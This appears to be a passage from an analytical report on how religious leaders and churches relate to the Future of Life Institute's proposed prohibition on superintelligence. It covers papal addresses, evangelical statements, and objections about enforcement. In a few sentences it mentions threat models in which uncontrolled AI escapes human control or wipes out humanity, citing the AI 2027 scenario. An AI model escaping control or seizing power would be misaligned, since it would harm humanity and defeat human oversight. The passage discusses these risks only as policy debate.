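This is nearly the same demand as the Statement's. The Joint Statement requires that "we", apparently humanity in general, agree that superintelligence is safe, while the Statement leaves that judgement to scientists. The Joint Statement also defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. That is the looser definition from FLI's press release, so the drafters had probably seen some of FLI's material. FLI's text calls for a prohibition, whereas the Joint Statement's moral red line is not necessarily a law.

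Kristine Torjesen signed for BioLogos, an organisation that promotes the compatibility of science and Christian faith. Christian Daily reports that she based her decision on the biblical commands to love one's neighbour, protect "the least of these" and care for creation. She worried about biased answers from chatbots, the use of facial recognition to find and arrest members of minorities, and autonomous weapons, which she wants countries to ban. All of these concern AI that already exists or could exist soon. Her signature on this separate document should not count as support for FLI's Statement.

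The participants' plans after the summit also mostly concerned present-day AI. Computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities would build a tool to grade AI systems on how accurately they portray religious faith. Tyler Deaton, the foundation's founder, predicted that many systems would get an F.

Many of the same people met again in Athens in May 2026. The National Association of Evangelicals reported that participants, including Kim, reaffirmed the Joint Statement. Moore also attended, and Church News (2026) reported that he praised a speech by Gerrit Gong, a Latter-day Saint apostle, and thought it could last for a century. The organisers mainly wanted to persuade AI developers to reflect accurately the good that religion and ethics do in the world. A company could do this and still try to build superintelligence.

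### Kim's argument from Genesis

Kim explained his thinking more fully in *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, published in The Wall Street Journal in July 2026. He writes that the idea of the image of God supported the power of kings in the ancient Near East, whereas in Genesis every human being bears that image, "man and woman, slave and sovereign". Kim argues that this belief underlies Christian ideas of dignity, equality and justice, and that the point of all technology is to elevate human worth.

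If human worth does not depend on rank, it presumably does not depend on ability either, so a machine that outperformed everyone at everything would not reduce it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people would matter less once machines became smarter, but it does not show that building such a machine is wrong. To show that, Kim needs a further argument about what the machine, or its owners, would do to people.

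In the essay, Kim mainly criticizes commercial pressure. He argues that the market alone will not protect children, truth or human dignity, and that religious communities should help shape policy because they have spent millennia on those concerns. He wants regulation to be "a guardrail, not a brake", which is a strange phrase from someone who has called for a prohibition. He could reply that a guardrail stops drivers only at the cliff's edge and leaves the rest of the road open, but the image still suits rules about how companies build AI better than a ban on one kind of AI.

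Max Tegmark made a stronger argument for stopping early in a July 2025 conversation with Kim on the National Association of Evangelicals' podcast. Kim asked how wisdom could keep up with technology. Tegmark answered that people had made cars safer by learning from accidents, inventing the seat belt, the airbag and the traffic light. But when a technology is so powerful that even one mistake is unacceptable, he said, engineers have to work out beforehand what could go wrong, as NASA did before sending astronauts to the moon.

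The moon programme is an imperfect example, because three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967 and NASA redesigned the spacecraft only afterwards. But NASA could recover from the fire, and Tegmark argues that humanity might not recover from a superintelligence that went wrong. If he is right, it makes sense to demand proof of safety before anyone builds one. Kim signed the Statement three months later, and this argument may be part of the reason, though he has not said so.

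In its dealings with Congress, Kim's National Association of Evangelicals has concentrated on more immediate problems than superintelligence. It opposed the ten-year ban on state AI rules, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1, and welcomed a law that requires online platforms to remove sexually explicit images published without consent. It also joined other religious groups in asking for limits on chatbots that encourage self-harm or addiction.

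### The Pro-Human Declaration

In March 2026 *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* repeated the demand for a prohibition as part of a longer list of principles. The signers warn of a "race to replace", in which machines replace people first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. This warning is closer than FLI's single sentence to the worries about work and relationships in the letter to Trump and the Joint Statement. By late 2026 the declaration had the support of 908 people and 313 organisations.

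Dawn reported that the Congress of Christian Leaders, which Moore leads, endorsed it alongside the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. This is good evidence that he still supports a prohibition. It is not clear whether Kim has signed. He called for a "pro-human worldview" in his Wall Street Journal essay, but many people had adopted the term by then, so this is weak evidence that he did.

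Another poll published by the Future of Life Institute, *New Poll* (2026), found that more than eight in ten of 1,004 likely American voters supported human oversight of AI systems. The pollsters asked people to choose between opposing statements, which can make opinions look firmer than they are.

### What had changed since 2019

American evangelicals had already issued a major statement on AI in April 2019, through the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the Southern Baptist Convention's public policy arm. The commission's president at the time was Russell Moore, a different person from Johnnie Moore. About 65 evangelical leaders endorsed the statement at first, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019).

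They too started from the belief that God made humans in his image. They affirmed in twelve articles that AI could reduce suffering, denied that any machine could be a moral agent, and condemned manipulative data collection and the use of AI for sexual pleasure. They required "human oversight or review" for lethal military action, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, but set no limit on how capable AI might become. "We do not fear what is to come", they wrote, because nothing people create could "supplant humanity as His image-bearers".

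That confidence is consistent with what Johnnie Moore and Kim signed in 2025. The 2019 signers meant that no machine could take humanity's place before God, but a machine could overpower people without taking that place. They also said that technology should never "usurp or subvert the dominion" God entrusted to humans. Someone who accepts this and thinks a superintelligence would probably take control has a religious reason to oppose building one. The new element in 2025 was the belief that companies might build one soon.

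Tripp Parker, a machine-learning manager at Amazon who reviewed the 2019 text before publication, praised it but found it somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects AI developers. Moore and Kim have since paid more attention to developers' motives. Moore wanted a council whose members were not all thinking about profit, and Kim does not trust the market to protect human dignity.

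## Do churches share the signers' position, and do the objections to it hold?

Benanti, Moore and Kim signed the Statement as individuals. Neither the Holy See nor Kim's National Association of Evangelicals appears to have endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, though both want governments to regulate AI. Pope Leo XIV comes closest to the Statement when he warns about powerful systems that nobody can control, but he has asked instead for international oversight and a ban on autonomous weapons.

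### For whom the signers speak

Moore has some institutional backing, because his Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed the Pro-Human Declaration, which includes the prohibition on superintelligence. That endorsement is little evidence of what ordinary churchgoers think.

Kim has less institutional support. His association publicised the Joint Statement but has not adopted it, and has lobbied Congress mainly on more immediate problems. A member church could oppose the prohibition without contradicting any of the association's policies.

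Benanti's position is easier to compare with his church's, because the pope has set out his own views at length.

### What Leo XIV asks for

Leo presented his encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. The Associated Press's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) summarises it as a call for robust regulation and for developers to work for the common good rather than profit. A company that obeyed even strict rules of this kind could presumably still build a superintelligence.

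Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility mean. He would probably say the same of a machine that outperformed everyone at everything, so the passage gives no reason to stop AI development at any particular level of ability. He has cited paragraphs 97 and 104 for the responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" AI's applications. This is closer to the Statement, but it concerns how AI is used, while the Statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A hospital, for example, can refuse to use a diagnostic program without objecting to its development.

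He goes further on human control, citing paragraphs 198 to 200 to say that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". People supervising a machine that reasoned far beyond them could hardly be informed in any useful sense. Taken strictly, this requirement would keep a superintelligence out of courts, armies and border posts, but it would not stop a company from building one.

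Leo had an obvious opportunity to ask for more on 30 October 2026, when the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) co-sponsored a meeting at the Vatican between scientists and members of its AI commission. According to Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI*, Stuart Russell said that the leading developers were trying to produce superhuman machines and that humanity must "turn aside from this trajectory before it is too late". Tegmark said the Vatican could help steer AI onto a better path.

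Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, offered the participants five considerations, none of which was a prohibition on superintelligence. He did say that a reliable system that serves people is worth more than an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. Anyone who accepts that comparison has a good reason to support the Statement's first condition, but Leo did not draw that conclusion himself.

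He called international institutions perhaps the most urgent need, arguing that the principles are already well known but the world lacks bodies that can put them into practice. The English text in Marcus (2026), in *Report from the Vatican*, lists "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", along with remedies for any harm. A court can compensate the victim of a biased hiring program or a wrongful arrest, but remedies would be no use against the danger Russell described, because nobody would be left to compensate.

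Leo may yet go further. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who spoke at the meeting, said he agreed with many of Tegmark's recommendations for what the Vatican commission "might put forward", so FLI was evidently trying to influence the commission's proposals. The Academy's president, Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, was more reserved, saying that scientists, institutions and the Church approach AI from different points of view but share the question of how to keep it serving people.

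### "Disarming" AI

Leo's best-known phrase on the subject, that AI must be "disarmed", comes from paragraph 110 of the encyclical and refers to more than weapons. In October he used it right after talking about people whom a machine puts on a target list or in a border control database. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) also takes the phrase to include breaking monopolies over the technology and keeping algorithms under human control.

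His main statements of that autumn divide as follows:

| Address | On weapons | On AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Pontifical Academy of Sciences, 24 September | Autonomous weapons and cyber capabilities bring new dangers if they lack safeguards and human oversight | Surveillance, manipulation, discrimination, and heavy use of energy and water |
| UNESCO in Paris, 25 September | | New technologies must serve people and not become an instrument of domination |
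| Meeting with AI scientists, 30 October | States should take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons | No rights or legal personhood for machines, benefits for those most in need, and international oversight |

The weapons ban is the only outright ban in the table, and Leo XIV moved towards it between September and October 2026. In September he warned in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026) about autonomous weapons developed or used "without adequate safeguards and human oversight", which does not rule out weapons that have both. By the end of October he was encouraging the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards a ban.

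A pope can support a ban on autonomous weapons more easily than the Statement's ban on superintelligence. The weapons exist or soon will, and governments already have a forum for talks. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had already urged governments to use the Geneva conference to start negotiating a binding treaty. The moral principle is also unconditional. Pope Francis told the G7 in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and no scientific finding would change that. The Statement's prohibition, by contrast, could end once scientists and the public were satisfied.

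The Vatican has also given practical help to campaigners against AI in nuclear weapons. In July 2026 it hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates at Castel Gandolfo, where participants signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) notes that the organisers explicitly presented the gathering as following from the encyclical.

Speaking about the climate in his September address, Leo also said that people cannot respond only after disaster has struck, and that science should consider from the outset what its choices may mean for humanity. That argument would help the Statement's supporters, and Tegmark had told Kim much the same about superintelligence.

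### Catholic experts on a slowdown

In September 2026, people inside the AI industry called for restraint. In *Experts*, the reporter Gina Christian (2026) lists Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark among those who urged a slowdown. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the American government to back an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. Two Catholic experts told her that these warnings were worth heeding.

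Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company Longbeard makes a question-answering system trained on Church teaching, called them "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do, so others should greatly respect their judgement.

Green's argument is sound but limited. Companies that warn that their own product is dangerous appear to be speaking against their own interest. But a slowdown can also benefit a company that is already ahead, particularly if the rules burden newcomers more, and the same employees are well placed to shape those rules. Their knowledge is therefore more useful for judging the danger than for choosing the remedy. A slowdown is also weaker than a prohibition, since a company could keep to the agreed pace and still reach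 superintelligence later.

Benanti's reaction was guarded. In remarks to Reuters carried by The News International, he said, "This is not happening on day zero for the Holy See", apparently meaning that the Vatican had been working on the matter long before the chief executives spoke about it. He added that AI could change society on a scale that is very hard to predict. He had just attended an AI summit hosted by King Charles, where the discussions were confidential. In the published remarks, he neither repeated nor withdrew his call for a prohibition.

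### Working with the companies

Some church leaders try to influence AI developers directly. Church officials and executives from companies such as Google and LinkedIn have met for nearly a decade in talks known as the Minerva Dialogues, according to the American bishops' conference (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops some of the most capable AI models, spoke at the presentation of Leo XIV's first encyclical. In his own address, the pope thanked Olah and, in the name of the Church, accepted his invitation "to walk together" (Leo XIV, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026).

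The case for this approach is that engineers are making moral choices now. They decide how a chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal, or when it should refuse an instruction, and no treaty will settle such details in time. A priest or rabbi who has counselled people for decades may know things about grief or temptation that a programmer doesn't. Such advice can also reach hundreds of millions of users without waiting for legislation.

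Critics can fairly object that advising AI companies distracts from regulation. A company may welcome advice on how its model should behave while ignoring advice on whether to build the next one, and legislators who see a photograph with a cardinal may conclude that the industry is taking care of its own ethics. Advisers also cannot force a company to follow their advice. If a model's good behaviour drives customers away, only a law that also binds competitors will reliably preserve that behaviour.

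Leo, at least, has kept calling for regulation while taking part in talks. He accepted Olah's invitation at the presentation of an encyclical that called for robust rules, and five months later he was asking for independent oversight. The risk that talks will replace regulation is greater when religious groups mainly ask for AI to portray faith accurately, as they did at the Athens meeting that Kim and Moore attended. A company can easily grant that request and then expect some goodwill in return.

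### Could anyone enforce the prohibition?

Religious critics of the Statement itself are hard to find, and the most developed objections come from people who write about AI policy. Dean Ball, who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, argued that governments could not implement the prohibition without halting research or creating a dangerous global authority.

The dilemma arises from the Statement's first condition, which requires scientists to agree that people can build a superintelligence safely. That is difficult to establish while nobody is allowed to build one. If governments allow no exceptions, scientists may never get the evidence they need, and the prohibition would then become permanent. Governments could instead allow one supervised project, but whoever runs it could end up with a monopoly on superintelligence.

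Tegmark partly answers this objection with his comparison to the moon programme. Engineers can learn a lot about a dangerous machine before they switch it on, and the Statement allows them to study weaker systems. Russell likewise wants developers to pursue designs "guaranteed to remain under control", so that confidence would come more from the design than from a trial run. But neither man can promise that a method that works on weaker systems will still work on one that outthinks its designers. If it might fail, the scientists could reasonably withhold their agreement for decades.

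Some advocates of caution have also taken the danger of a global authority seriously. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and their co-authors described two possible futures in the scenario *AI 2027*. In one, the race continues and AI systems that nobody controls eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the American government slows down, gathers computing power into a single supervised project and learns to control its systems. A small committee then has power over everyone's future, and things turn out fairly well only because its members use that power fairly well.

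The second future looks a lot like what Ball fears, but it involves no prohibition. Power becomes concentrated because somebody builds a superintelligence, and a company that built one without any global authority would hold much the same power. Ball's objection therefore counts most against an authority that builds a superintelligence itself. An inspectorate that only stops others from building one, like the supervisor proposed in the Fraternity appeal, is less dangerous.

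An inspectorate would still need the power to enter laboratories and shut them down in countries that don't trust one another. Supporters of the prohibition have not explained how to get America and China to accept this, and Donald Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". Ball's objection is also incomplete, because the difficulty of stopping developers doesn't make it safe to let them continue if they cannot control what they are building.

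Leo's proposal has a milder version of the same problem. He wants effective international institutions but has not said what powers they should have. The Catholic principle of subsidiarity gives him a reason for care, since it counts against giving a distant body sweeping authority. But it also allows a higher body to act where lower ones cannot, and no single country can stop a worldwide race.

### Are tools enough?

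In calling superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary", Moore assumes that AI tools will be enough. This was easier to believe when people could picture such tools as programs each built for one job.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). The model was general-purpose and had not been designed for geometry. If the most valuable results come from making models more general, developing the tools Moore wants also brings the machines he fears closer.

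He can reasonably reply that the Statement prohibits only superintelligence. A model can settle an 80-year-old geometry question and still fall well short of superintelligence, so it would remain legal. In his letter to Trump, Moore asked for powerful tools and did not say they had to be narrow.

But "tool" then needs another meaning, and the signers and their allies use the word in more than one way. When Leo says that machines are tools and not persons, he is describing what they are, and a superintelligence would be a tool in that sense too. In the Fraternity appeal, AI is a tool as long as people keep authority over it. The OpenAI model passes this test because mathematicians could check its proof line by line, although none of them had found it. A machine's plan for a national economy or a war would be much harder to check, because there is no agreed method of proof and the mistakes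 might appear only years later.

By that standard, a system becomes more dangerous than a tool when people can't check and correct its results, whereas FLI's definition of superintelligence depends on how widely a system outperforms people. A system that was brilliant at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else could escape its makers' control without being a superintelligence, and the Statement would not prohibit it.

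Enforcement also weakens the reply that only superintelligence is at stake. Regulators would have to step in before a system became superintelligent, so they would probably block some general models that would have produced cures or proofs without ever becoming dangerous. Ball is right that research would suffer to that extent. How much it would suffer depends on where regulators set the limit, which the Statement doesn't specify.

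The meaning of "superintelligence" has also become less clear. Silverman reports that in September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The order doesn't change the law, but a bill that copied the Statement's sentence without its definition could now look like a ban on AI in general.

Leo's encyclical also supports a religious argument against Moore, though Leo has not made it. He writes in paragraph 161 that justice requires access to the benefits of innovation, including care and knowledge. If a superintelligence could cure a disease that no lesser system could, it would be necessary for patients with that disease, and a long prohibition would harm them. Moore cannot show in advance that no such disease exists.

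He doesn't need to, because the Statement requires only that the benefits can wait until scientists agree that the machine is safe and the public wants it. A patient has little to gain from a cure if the machine that finds it also escapes human control. Saying that the benefits can wait is more modest than saying "completely unnecessary", and much easier to defend. But it does commit the Statement's supporters to fund research that could one day lead scientists to agree that the machine is safe, because otherwise patients would be waiting for a consensus that nobody was working towards.
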